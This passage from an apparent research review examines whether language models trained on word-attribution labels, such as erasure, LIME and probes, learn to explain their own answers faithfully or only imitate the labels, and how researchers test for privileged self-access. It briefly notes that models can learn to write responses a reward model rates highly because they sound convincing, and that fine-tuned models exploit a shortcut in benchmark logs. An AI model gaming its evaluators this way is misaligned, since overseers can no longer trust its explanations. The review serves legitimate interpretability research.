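For example, suppose a tool always names the most emotional word in a post, and a model's classifications depend on that word in 90 percent of posts. The labels are then 90 percent correct. A model that imitates them perfectly is wrong about the other 10 percent of posts, such as "I hate that this concert has to end" when "concert" decided the answer. An explanation would help a user most on those posts. A model could in principle learn the right word for every post from labels that are only 60 percent correct, if the errors are random and the correct labels depend on the model.

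The accuracy of the labels therefore does not show how much a model can learn about itself from them. A better test would be to apply the tool to two models that rely on different words in the same posts and check whether the labels differ.

### Correct labels can teach a shortcut

Ordinary training and testing only show that a model matches the tool on texts like those in the training data, while a perfect imitator would match it on every possible text. Even when the labels are correct, a match doesn't show how the model produces its answers. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives a clear example from a related task, in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. The benchmark's makers had inserted each error themselves, so they knew the right answer. But in 310 of the 311 logs from one agent, the agent's written reasoning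 happened to stop right after the faulty step.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two language models on these labels, twice each. All four models identified the correct step in 99.7 to 100 percent of logs not used in training, about 41 points more than GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. They then used another model to add plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. The fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while accuracy fell by at most 9 points for models without this fine-tuning.

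A model trained on correct erasure labels could take a similar shortcut by always naming the most emotional word. Researchers would have to test for this with posts where the most emotional word doesn't have the highest erasure score.

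## What happened when language models were trained on attribution labels?

Doi and colleagues trained a separate copy of each Tulu 2 model for every task and style of explanation, with one pass through the 50,000 examples. Each trained model then classified about 5,000 new texts and explained its answers. Doi and colleagues scored the explanations with Madsen and colleagues' self-consistency check. They replaced top words with the marker "[REDACTED]" and gave redacted texts and counterfactuals back to the model as it had written them. An explanation passed if the model then changed its answer. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed before and after training.

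| Model and task | Top word | Redacted text | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment of posts | 12.0 → 30.0 | 10.2 → 27.1 | 17.3 → 24.1 |
| 7B, sentence pairs | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.4 → 35.5 | 7.6 → 17.0 |
| 7B, news topics | 24.8 → 19.9 | 23.7 → 32.3 | 8.7 → 24.9 |
| 13B, sentiment of posts | 14.0 → 25.5 | 11.0 → 20.4 | 30.3 → 59.5 |
| 13B, sentence pairs | 17.7 → 29.9 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 24.3 → 19.2 |
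| 13B, news topics | 18.5 → 28.1 | 14.9 → 26.5 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Training raised the pass rate in 15 of the 18 combinations and more than doubled it in six. The clearest exception is the 7B model's top words for news titles, where the rate fell from 24.8 to 19.9 percent. Both figures come from more than 4,500 explanations, so the fall is too large to be chance variation in the test texts. But Doi and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the fall could still be due to chance variation between training runs.

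They also trained models on the correct classifications alone, to see whether any fine-tuning on these texts would have the same effect. It did not, as between 10 and 18 percent of those models' top words passed, mostly no better than before training. The gains therefore depend on the explanation labels, but this comparison doesn't show whether the models learned about themselves or about the labels.

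### Other things that training changed

Doi and colleagues scored only explanations that followed the instructions, for example by changing exactly one word. For the 5,000 posts, the untrained 7B model wrote 529 valid counterfactuals and the trained one wrote 4,215, so the pass rates of 17.3 percent before training and 24.1 percent after come from very different sets of posts. The share of all 5,000 posts with a valid counterfactual that passed rose from about 2 percent to about 20, mostly because the model had learned the format. The 13B model's pass rate on sentence pairs fell from 24.3 to 19.2 percent, but the first figure covers 536 texts and the second covers 4,874. Top words give the fairest comparison because at least 84 percent of them were valid even before training.

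Training on explanations also changed how accurately the models classified texts. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but their figures show large drops for models trained on top words. On news topics, accuracy fell from 75 to 53 percent for the 7B model and from 82 to 60 percent for the 13B model. On sentence pairs, the 13B model's accuracy fell from 81 to 65 percent. Both models became more accurate at classifying the sentiment of posts.

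This affects the pass rates because the trained model has to explain its new answers. If training has made the model less sure of those answers, it may change them more readily whichever word the experimenters black out, so the pass rate could rise even if the model names no better words than before. Doi and colleagues' two baselines, the untrained model and the one trained on correct classifications, cannot rule this out, but blacking out random words in texts given to the trained model could. Lower accuracy does not always raise the pass rate, however. On news topics, the 7B model's accuracy and pass rate both fell.

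### When labels and test use the same operation

The test of top words and redacted texts favours the labels, because erasure chose them with the same masking operation. On a task with two classes, the answer changes when its probability falls below one half, so for erasure's top word $w^*$ and any named word $w$,

$$w^* = \arg\min_w\, p(\hat y \mid x_{-w}), \qquad w \text{ passes if } p(\hat y \mid x_{-w}) < \tfrac12.$$

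If blacking out at least one word on its own would change the answer, blacking out $w^*$ changes it too. So for the sentiment of posts, no one-word explanation can do better on this test than the erasure label, given the same model and the same posts.

The next table gives pass rates for sentiment, in percent. The comparison between labels and trained models is rough, because the figures for labels come from 1,000 training posts and the original models, while the figures for trained models come from other posts and the models after training.

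| Style | 7B, labels | 7B, trained | 13B, labels | 13B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | 34.2 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 25.5 |
| Redacted text | 34.2 | 27.1 | 30.4 | 20.4 |
| Counterfactual | 33.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 | 59.5 |

With top words, the trained models came within about five percentage points of their labels. They had learned to predict the word that erasure would probably pick, without running the calculation. This is a useful skill, and it is close to the task in the prompt for posts, which is to name the most important word, "such that without this word the sentiment cannot be determined". In the other two tasks, the prompt is only to name the most important word, so the labels are based on a narrower question than the one in the prompt.

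The 13B model's counterfactual score is the only one higher than the score of the labels it was trained on. Counterfactual explanations have more room for improvement because erasure chose only which word to replace. The researchers asked the model for a replacement that fitted the opposite answer, and the word it gave was not necessarily the best one.

### Transfer to other tasks and styles

The 13B model trained on top words for posts improved by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news titles, two tasks for which it had seen no explanation labels. Training directly on those tasks gave 12.2 and 9.6 points, so about half of the benefit carried over. The model must have learned more than a list of emotional words, since such a list would not help it explain how it classifies news. With redacted texts and counterfactuals, the models had trouble explaining their answers on new tasks.

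Top-word training also helped when Doi and colleagues let the models name any number of words. On posts, the share of word lists that passed rose from 22 to 45 percent for the 7B model and from 23 to 44 percent for the 13B model. Longer lists pass more easily because they black out more of the text, but the advantage remained when the researchers compared lists of equal length. Top-word training gave no consistent advantage at equal length for redacted texts and counterfactuals.

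Transfer to counterfactuals is the most important result for the shared-operation problem. A model trained only to name words also became better at rewriting a post so that the model's own answer changed. Testing a rewritten post doesn't involve blacking out words, so being able to predict the effect of blacking them out is not enough to pass.

But the result is weaker evidence than it first appears, partly because some samples are small. The 13B model trained on top words wrote only 1,069 valid counterfactuals for the 5,000 posts, nearly the same number as before training, and only 175 valid redacted texts. For news titles, it wrote only one valid redacted text. Models trained on counterfactuals produced much larger samples, with more than 4,200 valid top words on every task. All three kinds of label also depend on erasure's top word, so a model that learns to predict this word can use it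 in any style.

Doi and colleagues asked whether the models had only learned tricks suited to the test. They took the 13B model trained on top words for posts and listed the words that appeared most often in its explanations that passed. The list includes "not", "no", "hate", "miss" and "love" for posts, and "Iraq", "Putin", "Google" and "Stocks" for news titles. In counterfactuals, the model added or substituted words such as "happy" and "terrible", but no negations. They take these differences as a sign that the model may have a general ability to explain itself, instead of a fixed habit tied to the training style.

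The lists rule out a fixed vocabulary, but a model could still have learned to name whichever word is most typical of the answer it has just given. That would produce emotional words for sentiment and the names of countries and companies for news, as in the lists, without any information about the model's own computation. The counterfactual list also begins with an entry for deleting a word, which changes a text in much the same way as blacking the word out, the operation used in training. Some of the transfer may therefore come from this similarity.

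Passing the counterfactual test shows only how a model behaves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at making edits that change their own answers, and that these edits also target words closer to the ones people mark as evidence. This fits Madsen and colleagues' warning that a model may pass by predicting what matters to people. The 2026 study also found that one way of prompting made the edits smaller and more like human explanations, but less faithful. It concludes that such edits are useful evidence of what a model relies on but do not give direct access to its reasoning.

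### Explanations chosen by LIME and Integrated Gradients

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B on preferences between explanations instead of one-word labels. In *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations*, a version of *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, they used DPO on the best and worst of five explanations. They built one set of preferences with LIME and another with Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG), which applies Integrated Gradients to one of the model's layers.

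On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, training on LIME labels raised the average rank correlation between the 8B model's attributions for its answers and for its explanations from 0.182 to 0.206. The worst of five explanations improved from 0.050 to 0.079 and the best from 0.313 to 0.335. These gains are small compared with using LIME to pick the best of five explanations from the untrained model, which would give 0.313. Training raised the average less than a fifth of the way to that score. The model's accuracy on the questions hardly changed.

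When Admoni and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the 8B model on only the best explanations, the average correlation fell to 0.107. They conclude that training needs the contrast between a better and a worse explanation. Alternatively, LIME's choice among five similar explanations may reveal little about what makes one better, so copying the chosen text would teach the model almost nothing. That would explain a lack of improvement but not such a large fall, so the fine-tuning must also have changed which prompt words LIME credits.

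Trained models can score higher by changing their explanations or by changing their answers. To separate these effects, Admoni and colleagues had the original model answer and the trained model explain. The table gives the average rank correlations on ECQA, multiplied by 100.

| Model and tool | Before training | Original answers, trained explanations | Trained answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
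| 8B, LIME | 18.22 | 20.22 | 20.58 |
| 3B, LIME | 22.52 | 22.65 | 24.71 |
| 8B, LIG | 42.52 | 42.65 | 43.66 |
| 3B, LIG | 36.72 | 37.17 | 41.90 |

For the 8B model with LIME, most of the gain remained when the original model gave the answers. For the other three combinations of model and attribution tool, about nine tenths of the gain disappeared. As Admoni and colleagues argue, their consistency scores are highest when the same trained model gives both the answers and the explanations. But those three combinations are of very little use to anyone who trains a model in order to understand the original one.

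The gains carried over to new question sets. On CODAH, another set of common-sense questions, the 8B model trained on ECQA scored 0.216, up from 0.195, although the score fell to 0.183 when the original model gave the answers. With a different model, Qwen2.5 7B, the worst and best explanations each improved by only about 0.0004, and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232. Admoni and colleagues see the same pattern in Qwen as in Llama, but changes this small are not evidence of improvement.

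### Gains that stay with one tool

If training had brought the explanations closer to what drives the model's answers, another reasonable tool should detect at least some of the change. Admoni and colleagues report that improvements are largely limited to scores from the tool used in training. They describe this result for training with LIME or LIG and for evaluation with a sampling version of SHAP, but the figures they tabulate are for models trained with LIG and evaluated with LIME. The next table shows those figures alongside the effect of the same training on LIG scores, again as average correlations multiplied by 100.

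| Model and questions | Judged by LIG | Judged by LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, common sense | 42.52 → 43.66 | 17.68 → 17.73 |
| 3B, common sense | 36.72 → 41.90 | 19.36 → 19.23 |
| 8B, science | 45.55 → 47.09 | 13.65 → 13.51 |
| 3B, science | 43.15 → 46.24 | 17.30 → 17.45 |

The 3B model gives the most informative comparison, because LIG training barely changed the 8B model's score even when measured with LIG. After LIG training, the 3B model's score on common-sense questions rose by more than five points when measured with LIG but did not rise when measured with LIME. The margins of error are around half a point in either direction, so a small improvement could have gone undetected with LIME, but probably not one as large as LIME training produced.

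Admoni and colleagues explain this by the tools' different definitions of importance, which are one reason tools disagree in general, but their own comparison suggests something stronger. They report how well LIME and LIG agreed when ranking the same explanations for 10,880 common-sense questions, with agreement of about 0.2 for "Top-1" and about 0.6 for "Top-3". They call this moderate agreement but define neither measure.

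With five explanations per question, these are the values one would expect from random rankings. Two unrelated rankings share their first choice with probability 1/5, or 0.2. Their top threes have on average

$$3 \times \frac{3}{5} = 1.8$$

explanations in common, which is 0.6 of three. If "Top-3" instead means that one tool's favourite is among the other's top three, the chance value is again 3/5. Under either reading, knowing which explanation LIME prefers gives no help in guessing which one LIG prefers. If the rankings are unrelated throughout, LIG puts the explanation that LIME chose in last place for about one question in five. DPO on LIME's preferences then pushes the model in a direction that is random from LIG's point of view, and gains that fail to carry over are what one would expect.

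We can't tell from this failure whether either tool is wrong. LIME and LIG could measure different real properties of the model, and training could have taught the model about one of them. Some of the disagreement could be noise from LIME's random sampling, and rerunning LIME on the same explanations would show how much.

Admoni and colleagues reject the idea that their models exploit the quirks of one attribution tool. They trained only on rank correlation, but cosine similarity also improved, by as much as 93 percent for the 3B model on ECQA. They argue that a model exploiting a tool's noise would do worse on a measure it had not been trained on. The 93 percent gain is for the worst of five explanations, whose cosine similarity rose from about 0.011 to 0.021, out of a maximum of 1.

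A deeper problem with the argument is that both measures use the same attributions. Suppose a prompt has three words, and LIME gives them the scores (2, 0, 4) for the answer, but three of the last word's four points come from a bias in LIME and not from the model. Before training, the scores for the explanation are (0, 2, 1), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.4 and a rank correlation of −0.5. If the model learns to write explanations that trigger the same bias, the explanation's scores become (0, 2, 4). The cosine similarity then rises to 0.8 and the rank correlation to 0.5, even though the answer still depends on the first word and the explanation on the second.

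Other results in the paper fit this criticism. When the 8B model trained with LIG on ECQA was scored with LIME, neither rank correlation nor cosine similarity improved; cosine similarity went from 0.096 to 0.092. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8B model's cosine similarity stayed at about 0.08 while its rank correlation fell by two fifths. Cosine similarity can evidently miss a large change in how the tool ranks the words. Where cosine similarity did improve, the models had not just learned something specific to rank correlation, but they could still have learned a pattern specific to LIME or LIG.

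### Training on other evidence of influence

Some researchers have used evidence about what influenced an answer in training without having a tool score every word. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) sampled ten responses per prompt, rated them with a reward model, and used the best and worst for DPO. It also ran the language model on an altered version of the prompt and used the response to decide when to give the reward model extra information. The evidence about influence therefore affects training only through the reward model's ratings, so the language model could also learn to write responses that get high ratings because they sound convincing.

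The experiments in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* get all their labels by inserting a word or phrase and checking whether the answer changes. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B learned to state whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The correlation between their replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when asked to explain their answers, the models usually failed to mention the words they could now identify.

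Reinforcement learning fixed this by rewarding a model for mentioning the inserted word if and only if it had changed the answer. The correlation between influence and mention reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. When the researchers tested the same models on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", Llama's correlation was 0.18 and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. Training on hints did not help either model with inserted words. The researchers read Llama's result as suggestive evidence of a general rule linking influence to disclosure. Even if so, most of what the models learned was specific to one kind of insertion.

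Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, found improvements that did carry over to another tool. They compared a model's written reasoning with the output of linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. In one task, the model answers questions such as "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?", which it can do by first recalling the spouse. The reasoning matches the probe if it names the spouse and the probe detects the spouse's name in the activations. In the other tasks, the model answers exam questions that come with a misleading hint or multiplies two-digit numbers step by step.

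Hong and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in three ways, then evaluated them with a second tool not used in training. Agreement with the second tool also improved in all 27 combinations of model, task and training method, though sometimes by much less than agreement with the probe. On the questions about relatives, fine-tuning Gemma on reasoning that matched the probe raised agreement with the probe from 0.45 to 0.69, but agreement with the second tool only from 0.45 to 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement).

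This fine-tuning used only accepted examples, with no rejected ones for contrast, and it performed best of the three methods on that task. So Admoni and colleagues' conclusion that contrast is essential does not hold for every kind of label.

The difference between these results and Admoni and colleagues' may come from what the tools measure. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, both tools give a yes-or-no label for the same property, such as whether the model used the hint. Their methods are also similar. The hint probe was trained on changes in the answer's probability when the hint appeared, and the second tool checks whether the hint changes the answer. LIME and LIG, by contrast, score dozens of words by different definitions. Transfer between similar tools is easier to achieve and is weaker evidence that a model has learned something beyond them.

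Hong and colleagues also tested what training had changed inside the models. It mostly changed what the models reported for hints and questions about relatives, but it changed how they calculated for multiplication. The researchers took multiplication problems where the written steps had come to match the model's computation, and replaced the intermediate results with wrong ones. This changed the output 29 percent of the time before training and 72 percent afterwards. The test is not independent of the probe's training labels, which came from the same kind of replacement, but the increase is a real change in behaviour. The multiplication models' explanations became more accurate partly because the models had started to follow the steps they wrote.

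## Do trained models draw on their own computation or only on the input text?

A model can often predict from the text alone which word mattered, so a correct explanation does not prove privileged access, meaning any advantage a model has in explaining itself that comes from being that model. Researchers test for this advantage by comparing the model with a different model trained on the same labels.

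### The test for privileged access

Researchers choose a target model and collect labels about it. They fine-tune both a copy of the target and a different model on the same labels, then compare the two on new texts.

The copy might do better only because it is the stronger model, so a fair test also swaps the roles. Let $A(e,t)$ be the accuracy of explainer $e$ on target $t$. Suppose it is the sum of the explainer's general skill $g_e$, the target's predictability $d_t$, and a bonus $b$ that applies only when a model explains itself. For two models $Q$ and $L$, skill and predictability then cancel out:

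$$b = \tfrac12\big[A(Q,Q) + A(L,L) - A(L,Q) - A(Q,L)\big].$$

Real accuracies may not add up exactly this way, but a value of $b$ near zero would mean that the models gain little accuracy from explaining themselves.

Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Looking Inward*. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical scenarios did better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same behaviour. A later reply argued that models are better at predicting any model that resembles them, so a model should predict itself best because it resembles itself most. The reply found no advantage beyond this effect of similarity.

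### Removed hints and copied activations

Li and colleagues applied the test to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks. The hint task uses the removal recipe, in which the explainer receives an exam question with a hint and predicts whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and if so, to what. They trained each explainer on about 12,600 questions and tested it on about 1,400.

In the other task, the explainer predicts how a change to the target's internal computation affects its answer. The researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers, and then on the same prompt with "Rome" in place of "Paris". In a step called activation patching, they copy the target's activations, the numbers it computes internally, from the "Rome" run into the "Paris" run at one word and one block of layers. Depending on the word and the layers, the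 target may still answer "France" or switch to "Italy". The explainer receives the sentence, the position, the layers and the copied activations, which the researchers insert into its prompt as if they were a word. It then predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.

The table shows how often explainers got both parts of the reply right, in percent.

| Task and target | Target explains itself | Other model explains it | Target without training |
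|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, Qwen | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Hints, Llama | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |
| Patching, Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching, Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |

On both tasks, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. The formula above gives a bonus of about 16 points for hints and 8 for patching. The untrained models did very badly. Untrained Qwen did badly on hints mainly because it predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases.

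The bonus for hints, however, is much larger for Qwen (25 points) than for Llama (7 points). This may be because the explainer has to state what the target would answer without the hint, whether or not it predicts a change, and it doesn't see the target's answer. Qwen can work this out by answering the question itself, whereas Llama has to predict how Qwen would answer. Qwen got this part right 90.6 percent of the time and Llama 71.6 percent.

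Qwen's answer without the hint is nearly enough information to solve the whole task. Li and colleagues chose hints at random from the four options, so about a quarter should match the answer Qwen would give anyway, and removing those should change nothing. Despite their attempt at balance, removing the hint changed Qwen's answer in 67 percent of the test questions. That leaves only about 8 percent where the hint differed from Qwen's no-hint answer but did not change it. An explainer given the no-hint answer could predict a change whenever the hint differed from it and be right about 92 percent of the time, without any information about how the hint had affected Qwen.

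The same rule would be right only about 62 percent of the time for Llama, which changed its answer in 37 percent of cases. Llama's hints were also easier to ignore, since they gave the answer to a "previous, unrelated question". Explaining Llama well requires predicting when a hint will change its answer, and Llama had only a small advantage over Qwen at explaining Llama. Much of Qwen's advantage may therefore come from predicting its own exam answers, and less from predicting how a hint affects them.

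The patching results also depend less on internal information than one might expect. When Li and colleagues left the copied activations out of the prompt, Qwen still scored 59.9 on itself and Llama 45.2. Both scores are higher than the other model's score with the activations. So each model keeps at least half of its advantage when the prompt gives it only the sentence, the position and the layers.

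Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the rest comes from architecture, because a model already works with activations in its own format, while another model has to learn to translate them. This could explain part of the patching result, but not the hint result, because the hint task involves no copied activations. Similarity between models also matters. When Li and colleagues had models describe the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, the closely related Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 itself.

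### The same two models on broader questions

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, repeated the test with Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, but asked about many kinds of behaviour. They looked for real user prompts to which a model responded unexpectedly, edited the prompts, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could return in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30. An explainer reads the original prompt and response and predicts whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

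Each model trained on 23,944 such predictions about itself, and a separate copy trained on the same number about the other model. Neither model was better at predicting itself than the other model was at predicting it. All four explainers came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but was not trained on the targets.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. Privileged access may be fragile, and they note that Felix Binder and colleagues found no privileged access with hints when using a different pair of models. Broader questions may also require more training data, if a model has to learn how the target generally behaves before inside information becomes useful.

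The two tests also give outsiders different information. Karvonen and colleagues show both explainers the target's response to the original prompt, while Li and colleagues show their explainers nothing the target wrote. If Qwen's advantage on hints comes mainly from knowing what it would answer, showing its response to every explainer should shrink that advantage.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes the model, and Karvonen and colleagues checked whether this matters. In a preliminary run, adding a penalty that kept Qwen's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged did not improve its predictions. *Introspective Coupling* reports evidence for another kind of privileged access, in which a model tracks such changes in itself even though its training labels do not reflect them.

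### Models without training in self-explanation

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found an advantage in models that had received no special training. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predict a particular word of one's own answer, such as the third
- predict one's choice in an ethical dilemma after careful reasoning
- pick out which of several similar questions led to a given answer
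- guess a secret word from clues one wrote earlier

When a model makes predictions about itself, it is not allowed to reason in writing first, because it could then produce the answer and read it off. Naphade and colleagues also had each model make these predictions about the others. On average, models did better on themselves than on the others, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time ($p = 0.021$).

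This comparison is weaker than Li and colleagues' in one respect, because the other models had no chance to learn from the target model's answers. The target might outperform them and still lose its advantage once they had seen a few thousand of its answers. The word-guessing task also hardly separates the models, since nearly all of them scored above 90 percent.

For the ethical dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's prediction with its immediate answer. Let $p$ be its probabilities for the two options after reasoning, $p'$ its prediction of them, and $p^*$ its immediate answer. They found

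$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') < \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one set of probabilities stands in for another. They conclude that the model has access to what it will decide later. But the measure punishes overconfidence heavily. Suppose a model chooses option A 60 percent of the time after reasoning, and its immediate answer gives A 95 percent. The divergence for the immediate answer is 0.56, while a prediction of 50 percent gets 0.02. A model could therefore do well by being cautious, without knowing anything about its later decision.

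Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps others predict it. A model might, for example, judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Other models then predict its judgement of a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

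$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored higher in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they see as evidence of privileged access. But the substitutes still gave about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what makes these explanations useful is not specific to the model. The other models were also explaining their own answers rather than the target model's, which makes them easier to outscore.

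Results on general tendencies are less favourable. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.24. The correlation was 0.28 using their predictions for "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 using the average of the other models' self-predictions.

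An average has an unfair advantage because individual errors partly cancel out. But Blandfort and Pawar also compared single models, and each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar finding, in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, than at predicting other models'. A model could still predict its answer to a particular question, as in Li and colleagues' hint task, even if it predicts its general tendencies poorly.

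### Labels that the text gives away

Another test for privileged access is how well a simple baseline can predict the labels from the input text alone. Singh and colleagues applied this test to two earlier studies that had reported introspection in language models.

In one study, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences about everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. They labelled each sentence using the model's own hidden states (its activations as it reads). After seeing a few hundred labelled examples, Llama could predict the labels of new sentences fairly well, which the researchers took as a sign that it could monitor its hidden states.

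Some of the labels, however, came from a classifier trained to detect from the hidden states whether an action was wrong. Llama could predict these labels by judging the action, without monitoring its hidden states. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier, its output still depended on the hidden states but no longer on whether the action was wrong. Llama's accuracy at predicting that output fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

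Other labels recorded where a sentence fell along the direction in which the hidden states varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from input embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before any further computation. The classifier did at least as well as Llama.

The second study tested cases where a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training, for example by claiming that Rome, not Paris, is the capital of France. Each of the two answers received one of three labels for how strongly it showed up in the model's hidden states. A classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", correctly predicted the true answer's label 50 percent of the time for Llama 3 70B and 57 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The models themselves were correct 46 and 48 percent of the time.

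These results remove the support for the earlier claims, but they do not show that models lack access to their hidden states. A model with access might also fail on shuffled labels, because a few hundred examples are not enough to identify an arbitrary pattern among thousands of numbers. Singh and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the shuffling experiment on a Qwen model that could take in more examples, and they got a similar result.

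Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which they define as a report that depends on internal states beyond what the input reveals. The other is second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own processing, such as "my answer was a guess". Accurate reports alone don't establish introspection in this sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers became unusually large, and it would often be right without representing anything about its own processing.

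Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects the change. They added trials where the prompt merely told the model to be obsessed with a concept. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B recognized real changes to its activations 40 percent of the time but attributed them to the prompt 38 percent of the time, so it may detect that something is unusual without identifying what.

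### What this means for word-importance labels

Labels that name the most important word are especially easy to predict from the input text alone, since a list of emotional words would predict many of them in sentiment classification.

If an attribution tool is deterministic and the model's weights $\theta$ are fixed, the tool's label $T(x,\theta)$ depends only on the input text $x$. An input-only baseline with enough examples and computing power could then learn to predict every label. So it only makes sense to ask whether a model explains itself better than a baseline with limited examples and computing power.

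Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) set such a limit in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. As Singh and colleagues describe their criterion, a model introspects only if it is more reliable than any method available to a third party at the same or lower computational cost. If $R$ is reliability and $c$ is cost, this means

$$R_{\text{self}} > \max_{m:\; c(m)\,\le\, c(\text{self})} R_m.$$

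To meet this criterion, a self-explanation has to beat a word list, which takes almost no compute, and a small classifier trained on the same labels. It doesn't have to beat erasure, because erasure takes many runs of the model.

Overall accuracy may not show whether a trained model draws on its own computation or only on the input text. Suppose a word list predicts 700 of 1,000 labels correctly and trained models predict 750. One model could be right on all 700 posts that the word list gets right and on only 50 of the other 300. Another could be right on all 300 posts that the word list gets wrong and on 450 of the rest. Only the second model would be much use for posts like "I hate that this concert has to end", where the obvious word may be the wrong one.

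Neither Doi and colleagues nor Admoni and colleagues used a baseline that measures how well the text alone predicts the labels, or how well a different model would learn them. Doi and colleagues' smaller model, for example, rose from 12 to 30 percent on sentiment. If another model trained on the same labels also reached 30 percent on the smaller model's answers, the rise would be no evidence of privileged access. If it reached only 20 percent, the 10-point gap would need another explanation, such as privileged access or a difference in skill between the two models.

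### Is simulating the answer enough?

A model may have privileged access without any inner monitoring. When Qwen has to state what it would answer without a hint, it can process the question as usual and report its answer. Singh and colleagues call this self-simulation, and note that Felix Binder and colleagues had already recognized it as a possible explanation for their own results. Self-simulation counts as privileged access but not as second-order computation, because the model uses its ordinary processing without needing to represent it.

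An experiment by Naphade and colleagues suggests how such an ability could arise. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 prompts with words assigned at random from a set of 50. Then they asked it what its first or second word would be, a question it had never seen in training. It had become better at naming the right word, although they made this easier by limiting its choices to the 50 words. Nobody could have guessed the words from the prompts, so the model must have used what it had learned about its own responses.

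A model may need only self-simulation to explain itself faithfully. A user who asks whether a hint changed the answer wants a correct reply, and it doesn't matter to them whether the model monitored itself or worked out what it would have answered without the hint. Second-order computation still matters for claims about introspection.

Naming the most important word is harder than predicting the effect of one hint. To predict a hint's effect, a model has to simulate one altered prompt, but to find the word that erasure ranks highest in a thirteen-word post, it would have to simulate and compare thirteen. It is unclear whether a model can do this while generating a one-word reply, and guessing the most emotional word is much easier.

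A model might instead report how much weight it gives to each piece of information. The best evidence for this comes from Plunkett and colleagues (2025), whose work Singh and colleagues consider the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose flats, holidays and other things for 100 invented people. Each person cared about five attributes, with weights that the researchers drew at random and never stated in the training data. When asked how heavily they weighted each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights driving their choices, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Further training on accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for people not included in that training.

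The preference weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense, and their replies before fine-tuning were unrelated to the weights. An input-only baseline would therefore have failed. The models reported something true about themselves that the question did not reveal, although they may have stored facts about their preferences instead of monitoring each decision. However, these preferences were the same across thousands of choices, whereas the most important word can be different in every text.

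## Can explanations become more accurate than their labels?

If a model draws on its own computation when it explains an answer, its explanation could be right even where its training label was wrong. To test this, researchers need labels they know are wrong about the model. They usually take explanation labels from the model before fine-tuning, which then changes some of the model's answers and so makes some of the labels wrong.

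### Explanations that follow new behaviour

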